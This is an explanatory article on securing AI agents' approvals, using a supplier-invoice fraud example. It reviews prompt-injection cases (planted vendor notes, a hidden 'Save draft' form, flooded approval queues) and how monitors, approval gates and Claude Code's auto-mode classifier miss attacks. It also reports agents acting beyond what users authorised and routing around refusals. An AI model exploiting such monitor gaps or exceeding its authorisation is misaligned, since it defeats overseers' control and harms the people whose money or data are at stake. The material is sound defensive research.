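The evidence for a decline in skill comes mostly from other uses of automation. A study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies raised the possibility that their own skills had declined, and there is early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent. The evidence on agents consists largely of developers' accounts and studies of how developers review an agent's work. For example, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow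 its stated plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. These are poor ways to check an agent's work, but they aren't evidence that the developers used to check it better.

Two of the experiments above offer little evidence that regular use of AI generally makes people worse at noticing errors. In HAT-Lab, frequent users noticed attacks slightly less often than occasional users (8.0% and 10.3%), but the difference could easily be chance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, experience with agents had no clear relationship with the number of defects people fixed. Neither study followed people over time, and the users they compared may have differed in other ways. A proper test would measure the same reviewers before and after several months of overseeing an agent.

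Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a longer plan. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents keep changing. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that people can adapt, since participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, but the researchers had shown them their results in between. An invoice clerk has much less chance to learn, because she may hear nothing about a false account she approved until the supplier complains, and if she catches a fraud by luck, nobody tells her that her method was poor.

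Another objection is that better explanations and records of the agent's work will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but point out that people seldom read them closely and that an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Better tools also can't help a reviewer who is exhausted or who no longer understands the work. They therefore propose changes to both the software and the organisation, in six groups:

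| Group | Example of a remedy | What it could mean for the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's | The clerk judges the change of account before she reads the agent's reasons |
| Choice of decisions | Reserve approvals for actions that need human judgement | She reviews changes of bank details but not every routine payment |
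| Monitoring of reviewers | Plant known errors and see who catches them | The company adds false account changes to her queue |
| Training and practice | Regularly do the work without AI | She processes some invoices herself each week |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | She does not spend a whole day approving changes |
| Roles and incentives | Separate reviewers from people who benefit from an approval | The company does not judge her by how many invoices she clears |

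This position paper doesn't test its remedies on people who oversee agents. Some have support from other fields. Planted errors, for example, have a long history in airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Others are the paper's own proposals. The paper acknowledges that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse in performance reviews, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without checking more carefully. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

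Even so, the invoice company could start with planted errors, provided that its software prevents any planted change from reaching a real payment. If the clerk approves six of 20 false account changes, the company can estimate her unsafe approval rate, which it can't do from her acceptance rate. She would also see false changes more often, and she would learn from each miss what she had failed to check, while she still remembered the decision.

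## How should an approval be designed when the source may be compromised?

The company can plant false account changes to measure how often its clerk accepts them. To lower that rate, it can change what she sees before she decides and exactly what her approval permits.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what an ordinary approval prompt leaves out. A company asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send its external auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor this file. The company allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can recognise the breach only if she remembers the original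 restriction and knows how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure because each step looks permitted and only the combination is forbidden. By contrast, a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which gives the reviewer four things:

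- the user's original instruction, word for word;
- the exact tool, file and recipient in the pending action;
- one statement of what the action would do in combination with earlier steps;
- links to the recorded events behind that statement, with any missing evidence marked as missing.

In the auditor example, the combined statement shows the reviewer that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction. This evidence comes from a separate monitor, which records the calls the agent actually makes and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of them.

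### Did the ledger improve decisions?

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the call. The third also showed the original instruction and a complete log of events in time order. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log, arranged differently.

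| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Adding information accounts for 22.5 of those points, and rearranging it accounts for the other 8.3. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the ledger's estimated advantage over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The evidence for showing reviewers the instruction and the history is therefore stronger than the evidence for arranging them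 as a ledger.

However, decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and reviewers turned down more legitimate requests. At the same rates, a clerk at an invoice company who received 100 legitimate requests to change account details would refuse about 14 with the ledger and eight with the conventional prompt.

These rates may not carry over to a real payment queue. Half of the study's proposals were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A clerk rarely sees fraud and may miss more of it. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

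The ledger also did not help with some of the cases it was meant for, those in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In these cases, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the ledger and the same number with the log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step account.

### Can the monitor find the evidence?

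The volunteers saw correct statements about what each action would do. In a working system, the monitor has to produce those statements, so a reviewer never sees a violation that the monitor misses.

The monitor tracks where each file came from. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor keeps all their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

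In the auditor example, report.csv therefore carries a record of the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file. The rule is cautious because it keeps a source on record even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before each consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

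Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 240 scripted decision points, half of them violations. It identified 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It identified a larger share of local violations (38 of 40) than of cumulative ones (69 of 80).

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, through 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs each, with and without blocking. Blocking reduced the number of malicious runs that ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks with blocking.

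The monitor depends on a complete record. With parts of the record missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. It also depends on the user's instruction. When it couldn't compare actions with that instruction, it detected 30 of the 80, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15. A company whose only instruction is "process supplier updates" gives the monitor little to compare an action with.

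The changed bank account would probably pass the monitor's check because the company allows the portal to supply account numbers. The monitor would find a violation only if the instruction required a second source.

### A card built from the action itself

An approval screen with the right headings can still mislead the user if the agent or the attacker writes the text under them. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page whose "Save draft" button submits a hidden form that transfers 5,000 to a thief's account. A confirmation prompt that copies the button's label asks the user whether to save a draft, and the user unknowingly approves the transfer.

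The Verifiable Action Card gets its contents from the executor, the software that will carry out the action. Just before an agent clicks a button, the executor reads the form behind it to find the real recipient, amount and destination. The browser displays these in its own window, which the web page cannot alter, and selects "Deny" by default. The card shows a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or asked only for information when the agent is about to submit something. When the action leaves the browser, the software compares the recipient and amount with the ones the user approved and stops the action if either has changed.

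In 293 trials with five language models, Irshad and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 78% of the time without confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and never with the card. Completion rates for legitimate tasks were almost the same, at 80%, 77% and 78%.

The zero depends on a simulated user who denied every action that carried a warning. The simulated user who saw the ordinary prompt, by contrast, believed any harmless-looking label. No people took part, so the result shows that the software put a warning on the attacks that reached the card, but not how often a person would heed it. The size of the test is also unclear, because the paper describes 24 scenarios in most places and ten in another.

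The warning rule would be less useful to the invoice company. It works when a user types the payee's name, but the portal's message starts the invoice agent, so no employee has typed the new account number. The rule would put the same warning on every legitimate account change as on the thief's.

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models, rather than people, decided whether to approve 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software had built from the actual call. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss, but its call also included a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused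 when they read the card, which listed both recipients.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals were a fault of the test, because the card showed placeholder text instead of a real message. Without them, the rate would have been 2%.

Most approval screens also have room for the agent's explanation, but the evidence on whether to show it is mixed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time with the trusted card, which protected no better than the agent's description alone. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the rate to 5%. The language models, however, made almost the same decisions with or without it. People may be more like the simulated approver, which is another reason to have the clerk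 record her own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

### What exactly does an approval permit?

A clerk may read an accurate card and approve it, but the agent may then run something else. To prevent this, the software has to tie her approval to the content she saw. European rules already require something similar for online payments. The code a customer enters must be tied to one amount and one payee, and it stops working if either changes.

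Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that applies the same principle to agents. It runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot control, and handles a request in five steps:

1. The agent asks to change a supplier's account number.
2. The gateway writes the request in a standard form, stores it and calculates its digest.
3. The gateway builds a card from the stored request and sends it to the clerk's phone.
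4. If she approves, her phone signs a message that contains the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored request once.

With H for the function that calculates the digest, the gateway runs a request only if

H(request now) = H(request approved)

If the agent comes back with a different account number, the two digests no longer match and nothing runs.

Many tools for building agents don't offer this protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten tools and could measure it in eight. Three, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, kept the approved action fixed, and one did so only partly. In the other four, including LangGraph and Agno, someone with the right access could change the action after approval. Developers can close some of these gaps themselves, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused task.

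UT Austin's lecture slides on agents, *Authorization you build*, include an example approval that also names the approver, expires after 15 minutes and contains a random number that the system accepts only once. Without that number, an agent could use one approval to make a $5,000 payment twice.

Even when the content of a request can't be altered, the reason for approving it can disappear while the request waits. The clerk may approve a new account at nine o'clock, and the supplier may call at ten to report a stolen password. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete request and resumes from the same point after approval, so the details can't change. *Authorization you build* also has the software recheck the facts behind the decision just before it acts. *Right to History* (2026) and *Faramesh* (2026) describe systems that check an approved action against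 the current rules a second time, in case somebody has withdrawn a permission. Such checks would stop the account change if the company had recorded the supplier's call in a place that the software checks.

Many products let a reviewer tick "allow similar", which approves future requests the reviewer hasn't seen. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because a single click also covered later requests. Their gateway never lets such an approval extend to a new recipient or account. The invoice company should have the same rule, since "allow similar changes from this supplier" would let a thief with the supplier's password make those changes without further review.

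### What should happen when nobody answers?

The clerk may be ill, asleep or busy when a request arrives. If silence counts as consent, the thief can get approval just by sending his message when the clerk is away, such as on a Friday evening. *Authorization you build* states that an operator's unavailability never implies permission. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, recommends refusing an approval request when its time limit passes, and requires refusal by default for actions that the software has put on hold because it lacks information. *Right to History* also treats an expired request as rejected.

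*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists two other safe choices, waiting indefinitely and waiting with one reminder, as long as the software never supplies the answer itself. One of the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues studied passes an unanswered request to a manager. This is sensible if the manager sees the same card and has time to read it, but a manager who receives 30 overdue requests at the end of the day may approve them all to clear the queue.

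Refusing is easy for the invoice company because the old account stays active and the supplier still gets paid. It is harder when doing nothing also causes damage. If a monitoring system reports that a database is filling up and nobody approves the repair, the database may stop working. The company needs to decide beforehand on a small step the agent may take if nobody answers, such as pausing a non-essential job that writes to the database, because an agent allowed to choose its own emergency measure could delete the data.

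*Agent-First Tool API* describes a design in which the agent can continue with other tasks while it waits for approval and receives a notice once someone has decided. But an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may look for another way to reach the same result, so the software has to apply the same approval requirement to every tool that can change the account.

Attackers can also flood the queue. A compromised agent could send so many requests that the clerk approves one to make them stop, or that honest requests expire before she reaches them. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests in any of the seven tools where they could test for one. In five of them, a single reply from the model created 20 pending approvals. Their own gateway limits the number, but floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver who read only the card's main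 fields and sometimes missed a difference. AARM's specification requires the software to cap the number of actions on hold and refuse new ones once it reaches the cap.

### A truthful card for a false claim

Suppose the invoice company adopts all of these measures. The thief logs in to the portal with a supplier's stolen password and enters his own account number. The supplier normally sends two $5,000 invoices a day. The clerk might see this card:

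| On the card | Where the software got it |
|---|---|
| Company rule: pay suppliers only into their own accounts | A policy that the company wrote beforehand |
| Action: replace the supplier's account ending 3120 with the one ending 8874 | The stored request |
| Effect: tomorrow's payments of $10,000 will go to the new account | The payment system |
| Source of the new number: supplier portal, valid signature | The record of incoming messages |
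| Confirmation from any other source: none | The record of completed checks |

Every line is true, and the agent didn't write any of them. The digest matches the request, and the software will make exactly the change the clerk approves. If she approves it, the thief receives $10,000 the next day.

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude from their analysis the case in which a person approves a harmful action that the card displays truthfully. The Ledger, the Verifiable Action Card and the gateway all protect the path from the agent's request to its execution. The false account number entered before the agent made its request, so a card that displays the request accurately will show the false number.

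Nothing on the card shows whose account ends in 8874. The last line is still useful because it shows the clerk what is missing. The company could make that line binding by having the software disable the "approve" button until someone records a confirmation from another source.

### Confirming the claim through a second channel

For a change of bank details, the obvious second channel is a telephone call to the supplier. The clerk has to use a number the company had on file before the message arrived, because a thief can put his own number in the portal or the remark. She should also call the supplier rather than accept a call from someone claiming to work there. The thief can then succeed only if he controls the supplier's telephone line or has an accomplice who answers it.

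If she reads out the new number and asks whether it is right, a busy employee may say yes without checking. She can instead ask the employee to read out the number from the supplier's own records, and compare it with the one on the card. This comparison also catches honest mistakes, such as a mistyped digit that would send the money to a stranger.

A call takes time, so the company may prefer to have software do some of the checking. Some banks offer a service that compares the intended payee's name with the name on the account. The answer comes from the bank that holds the account and doesn't pass through the portal. A mismatch is a good reason to hold the change, but a match is weaker evidence, since a thief might have opened an account under a similar name. Software can also check other kinds of signals through a second channel. For example, if a monitoring system reports that a website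 is down, a program on a different network can try to open the site before an agent restarts the server.

A check of this kind fails if it depends on the source being checked. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week experiment in which researchers attacked working agents. Two agents rightly distrusted an email sent in their owner's name, but they tried to confirm the owner's identity by messaging the owner's Discord chat account, which an attacker might also have controlled. The bank letter that HSBC asks suppliers to upload has the same weakness when a thief controls the login. Two monitoring dashboards that use the same error log also count as only one source.

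The result of the check should go directly to the approval software. If the agent runs the check and reports "confirmed with supplier", the clerk is again relying on text that the thief may have influenced. The bank's system can write its result straight into the record, and the employee who makes a call can enter the result under her own name.

### How much does a second channel help?

Let p be the chance that a thief takes over a supplier's portal login in a given year, and q the chance that he controls the second channel. To get a false account number past both, he needs both, and the chance of that is

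P(both) = P(portal) × P(second channel, given the portal)

If the two fail independently, the second factor is q. With p at 2% and q at 5%, the chance that both fail is 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or one in 1,000, so the second channel removes 95% of the risk.

Now suppose that the company confirms changes by email, and that the portal also sends its password resets to the supplier's mailbox. A thief who breaks into the mailbox can reset the portal password, enter his account number and answer the confirmation himself. Let s be the share of portal takeovers that also give him the second channel in this way. In the remaining takeovers he still has the ordinary chance q, so

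P(both) = p × [s + (1 − s)q]

The reduction in risk is p minus this amount, which simplifies to p(1 − s)(1 − q). The benefit therefore falls linearly as s rises. When s is 80%, the company gets only a fifth of the benefit it would get if s were zero.

| Share of portal takeovers that also give the thief the second channel | Chance that he controls both | Risk removed by the second channel |
|---|---|---|
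| 0% (independent) | 0.10% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.48% | 76% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 1.62% | 19% |
| 100% | 2.00% | 0% |

The percentages are invented, and a company will rarely know its own value of s, but it can look for common causes that raise s, such as a shared login or a shared vendor. If the vendor that runs the portal also keeps the directory of suppliers' telephone numbers, one break-in there gives a thief access to both. In the Drift case, Google eventually extended its warning to every integration connected to Drift, so a company that had compared data from two of those integrations would not have had two independent sources.

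A second approver doesn't help in the same way. *Authorization you build* suggests two people for irreversible actions, which makes sense against a careless or dishonest employee. If each reviewer independently accepted 24.2% of harmful proposals, the rate in the ledger study, both would accept only about 6%. But two clerks who read the same truthful card about the thief's account lack the same evidence, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

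Even the 0.1% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that failures are independent, which is more realistic for accidents than for attacks. A thief who learns that the company calls its suppliers will try to change the telephone number first, perhaps months before the bank details. The company therefore has to protect the telephone number on file as carefully as the account number. When a supplier reports a new telephone number, the clerk should call the old one to confirm the change.

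## What can limit the damage without a person?

Telephone checks and approval gates depend on an employee making the call or an approver noticing the problem. The company can also build limits into its software, so that a deceived agent can do less harm even when nobody is watching. Many of these limits depend on separating trusted from untrusted material, and their designers were mostly thinking of web pages and emails from strangers. The thief's message comes from the supplier portal, which the company trusts. The test for each limit is therefore whether it still works when the false message comes from a source that the company's own software marks as trusted.

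### Narrow permissions

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistake or compromise can reach, which is similar to OpenAI's "maximum completed effect". An agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools determine this radius, as do any services that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt removes none of these, so an agent told not to use a tool that can delete supplier records still has that tool.

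Agents often hold more permissions than their work requires. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico describes a calendar program with administrative access to a company's entire workspace and a database reader that can also write. The invoice agent also has more access than it needs if it can create invoices and send email. Once the company removes both permissions, a thief who controls the portal can't obtain a customer list or payment for an invented invoice, whatever he writes in the remarks. At worst, he can redirect payments for existing invoices, as with the fixed trigger. This limit passes the test because the payment system checks what the agent may do, regardless of who persuaded it.

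The company can also separate reading from writing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that gathers evidence and prepares a proposal, while a second identity with narrower rights carries out the approved operation. In the invoice example, the agent could read the portal's messages and file change requests, and a small program without a language model could update the payment record. The program would only need permission to change one field.

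Permissions can restrict the details of an action too. Progent, one of the defences Qu and colleagues review, lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. The company could permit a payment only if it matches an approved invoice and goes to the account in the supplier's record. The payment system would then refuse an account number the agent had taken from an email, but it would accept the thief's number once that number was in the record. Qu and colleagues point out that Progent's guarantees are limited to the rules somebody has written.

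Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. If the agent's key to the payment system expires after 15 minutes, a thief who steals it can use it only until then, unless he can also renew it. Drift held a refresh token for each customer, so short-lived access tokens alone might not have ended that theft sooner. Short lifetimes are still worth having, but they don't prevent the fraud in the invoice example, because that thief never needs the agent's key. He sends a message through the portal, and the agent obtains a fresh key for what looks like ordinary work and records the false number.

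### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A deceived agent can do harm even within its permissions by choosing the wrong steps. Some designs prevent this by deciding the steps before the model reads any outside text.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read their top three emails and send them to a colleague as a chat message. In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads the emails before it generates the instruction to send them, so a planted sentence could change the message or its recipient. In the safer design, the software stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then generates an instruction to send the variable's contents to the colleague. Because the model hasn't read the emails, nothing in them can affect its choice of tool or recipient.

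This works for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data independent, where one sequence of tool calls solves the task whatever the data contain. A request to complete everything due today on a to-do list is not data independent, because the model has to read the list to find out what to do. For some tasks that depend on the data, the software can give the data to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, an arrangement known as the Dual LLM pattern. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both CaMeL and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, use this pattern to keep untrusted data away from the model that plans.

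CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request, but nobody types a request when the portal's message arrives. The invoice company would have to write the plan beforehand:

1. Read the new account number from the message.
2. Put it in that supplier's record.
3. Pay the supplier's invoices on their normal dates.

The plan has no step for paying invoices early, so the thief's remark about bouncing payments has no effect, but the false account number still gets through. The protection against the remark works even though the company trusts the portal, as long as the software keeps all of the portal's text from the planning model, not just the text it classifies as untrusted.

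The company also gives up much of the benefit of using an agent. If an honest supplier writes that the new account is only for invoices in euros, the fixed plan has no step for that. The agent is now almost a fixed trigger, though this lets the company calculate its maximum loss again.

### Integrity labels and data-flow rules

FIDES also attaches labels to data. In the simplest version, an integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). When the software combines several pieces of data, the result gets the least trusted label among them, so T ⊔ U = U. The label on a tool call reflects what the model had read when it requested the call, and each argument has its own label. For a call with label ℓ₀ and arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, FIDES can enforce the rule that a consequential action runs only if

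ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

A company can relax this rule for particular arguments. It might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow the text to come from a web search. Ordinary software applies the rule, so clever wording has no effect on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of office-type tasks and prompt injection attacks. With suitable rules on, FIDES stopped every attack. With the rules off, every design they tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to some attacks, so the protection came from the rules, not the model's caution. Strict rules can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. Both models are old, so a current one might complete a different share of the tasks, but the rules don't depend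 on the model.

The perfect result depends on Costa and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can tamper only with untrusted data. They treat search results from a corporate database as trusted and those from the public web as untrusted. If the company labels its portal as trusted, the test does not cover the thief's message.

The trusted label may even give the thief's remark about a merger more influence. FIDES hides a tool result from the planning model only if showing it would change the label of what the model has already read. A trusted message doesn't lower the integrity of that material, so FIDES wouldn't hide the remark on integrity grounds.

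FIDES can label each field of a message separately, which gives the company three main choices:

| Labels on the portal's message | Thief's remark | Thief's account number | Honest supplier's account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trusted | The agent can read it and act on it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Remarks untrusted, account number trusted | Cannot cause a consequential action | Accepted | Accepted |
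| Everything untrusted | Cannot cause a consequential action | Refused | Refused |

The second choice is better than the first and gives up little, because the agent rarely needs a supplier's remarks to record an account number. But none of the choices lets the company accept the honest number and refuse the false one, because the label records only where a number came from, and both came through the portal. To do better, the company would have to treat a number as untrusted until confirming it through a second channel.

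A more detailed label can list everyone who could have written a piece of data. Once the company learns that a supplier's password has been stolen, it could use these labels to find every record that came through that login. This would make the clean-up faster, though it wouldn't have stopped the first payment.

Labels can also restrict where data may go, and this use is more reliable when the portal is compromised. The label on each piece of confidential data lists its permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a document that combines them. FIDES can block sending the document to anyone else. The rule is based on the customer list's labels and the recipient's identity, so an instruction from a trusted portal doesn't make an outside address acceptable. Costa and colleagues note that this rule alone doesn't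 prevent prompt injection, but it limits what a successful injection can leak.

### Rules on the action itself

AARM places the check at the point where the agent's request reaches another system, such as the payment software. Errico's reason is that the agent's own software reads untrusted material and may already be under an attacker's influence. AARM divides actions into four categories:

| Category | What the software does | Possible invoice example |
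|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always blocks the action | Deleting the company's payment history |
| Context-dependent deny | Blocks a normally permitted action that conflicts with the task | Emailing supplier records to an outsider after reading them |
| Context-dependent allow | Permits a normally blocked action that the task clearly requires | Deleting a duplicate record at an employee's request |
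| Context-dependent defer | Suspends the action until more information arrives | Changing the same supplier's account twice in one week |

Forbidden actions stay forbidden whatever the portal sends. For the last three categories, however, the software's decision depends on the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the results its tools returned, some of which come from the portal. A remark about a merger in those results could therefore make a false account change look consistent with the rest of the task to both the agent and the checking software.

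The company can set equally firm rules for bank details by basing them on facts it records itself. Its software can track how many accounts have changed today, how long ago each one changed and how much each payment is worth. These facts don't establish whether a new account number is genuine, but the software can use them to refuse an eleventh change in one morning or a payment to an account changed an hour ago. The count has to cover every tool that can change an account, and the times have to come from the company's own clock, not the portal's message.

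AARM is only a specification, so it has no measured failure rate. The amount a rule of this kind saves depends on the rule, and one can calculate it for the invoice company.

### Caps and holds on the invoice payments

With no limit on account changes, a thief who redirects payments meant for ten suppliers, each with two $5,000 invoices a day, takes $300,000 in three days. If the company allows only two account changes a day, he can redirect payments for two suppliers on the first day, four on the second and six on the third. He takes $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 on those days, for a total of $120,000, which is 60% less.

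With k changes allowed per day and a daily loss of v for each redirected supplier, the loss after D days is

k × v × D(D + 1) / 2

until the thief has reached all ten suppliers on the fifth day. After that, he takes $100,000 a day, just as he would have without the cap. The cap therefore saves a fixed amount of $200,000 however long the fraud continues, and it saves nothing if he redirects only one supplier.

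By contrast, a hold delays payments. Suppose the software holds every payment to a new account until three days after the change. If the company discovers the fraud within those three days, it cancels the held payments and loses nothing. Otherwise, on the fourth day, the software releases the $300,000 it has held, along with that day's $100,000. The table shows the total loss by day of discovery, assuming the company discovers the fraud at the end of the day.

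| Limit | Found after 3 days | Found after 5 days | Found after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two changes a day | $120,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Three-day hold | $0 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | $0 | $180,000 | $800,000 |

Both limits pass the test, because neither depends on whether the portal's information is true. They give the company time, which helps only if the company uses it. The software could notify the supplier during the hold, using the contact address on file from before the change, so that an honest employee there can object.

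This protection causes delays for honest suppliers. A supplier that really has changed banks receives its first two payments three days late, and by the end of the third day the company is holding back six of its invoices, worth $30,000. That could be a serious problem for a small business with wages to pay. Under the cap, if five suppliers change banks on the same day, the fifth supplier's new account doesn't take effect until the third day. False changes also count toward the cap, so honest suppliers may wait longer during an attack.

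The company can reduce the delay by paying the old account during the three days, much as Oracle's software does while a change awaits approval. Most honest suppliers would get their money on time if they kept the old account open. This also reduces the loss if the company discovers the fraud late. After five days without a cap, the thief would have received two days of payments, or $200,000, instead of $500,000.

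### What can the company undo?

Reversing an action can limit the harm, but restoring the right account number doesn't bring back a payment already sent to the wrong one. A hold is useful partly because it keeps the payment in the company's own system, where it is still easy to cancel.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when they tested coding agents with YoloFS, a system that shows an agent which files each command changed and lets it undo the changes. In 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking program secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The agent undid changes in 66 of the runs, but 35.3% of all runs still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any safeguard. On SABER, a second set of 682 tasks that included leaks of secret data, YoloFS did no better than no safeguard. The harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% without, a gap too small to show that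 YoloFS made matters worse. Wu and colleagues explain that a password can't be recalled once the agent has sent it.

Undoing also requires an intact copy of the old state. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that no credential available to the agent be able to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent may still need to see whether the latest backup succeeded. The token that the PocketOS agent found gave it the kind of access this rule excludes. Under this rule, the agent can't destroy the backups even if content from a trusted source, such as the portal, leads it to try.

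### Automated reviewers

A company could also replace the human approver with a second model. Claude Code's auto mode does this for coding. Some actions, such as searches and edits to project files, run without review. A classifier checks the rest, including commands and requests to outside services. Its quick first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

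Anthropic reports in its engineering account of auto mode that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to overwrite the project's history.

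Anthropic published better results in August 2026. In the study where human testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier with artificial examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. None of the 720 prompt injection attempts by another firm, Trajectory Labs, succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That last result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it. Anthropic paid for these tests and sells the product, though it also published the misses.

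Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that were clear in purpose but vague about scope, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. For each request, they decided in advance which jobs, files or services the user had authorised Claude to touch. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142.

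| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' ordinary tool calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overreach | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

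Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one model, in April 2026, on invented tasks, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Their result still matters to the invoice company, because a wrong account number in a routine update is more like a wrong job number in a routine cancellation than like an obviously dangerous command. The reviewer has to decide whether the target is the right one, and it did worst on that kind of decision.

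### Does the reviewer read the same false evidence?

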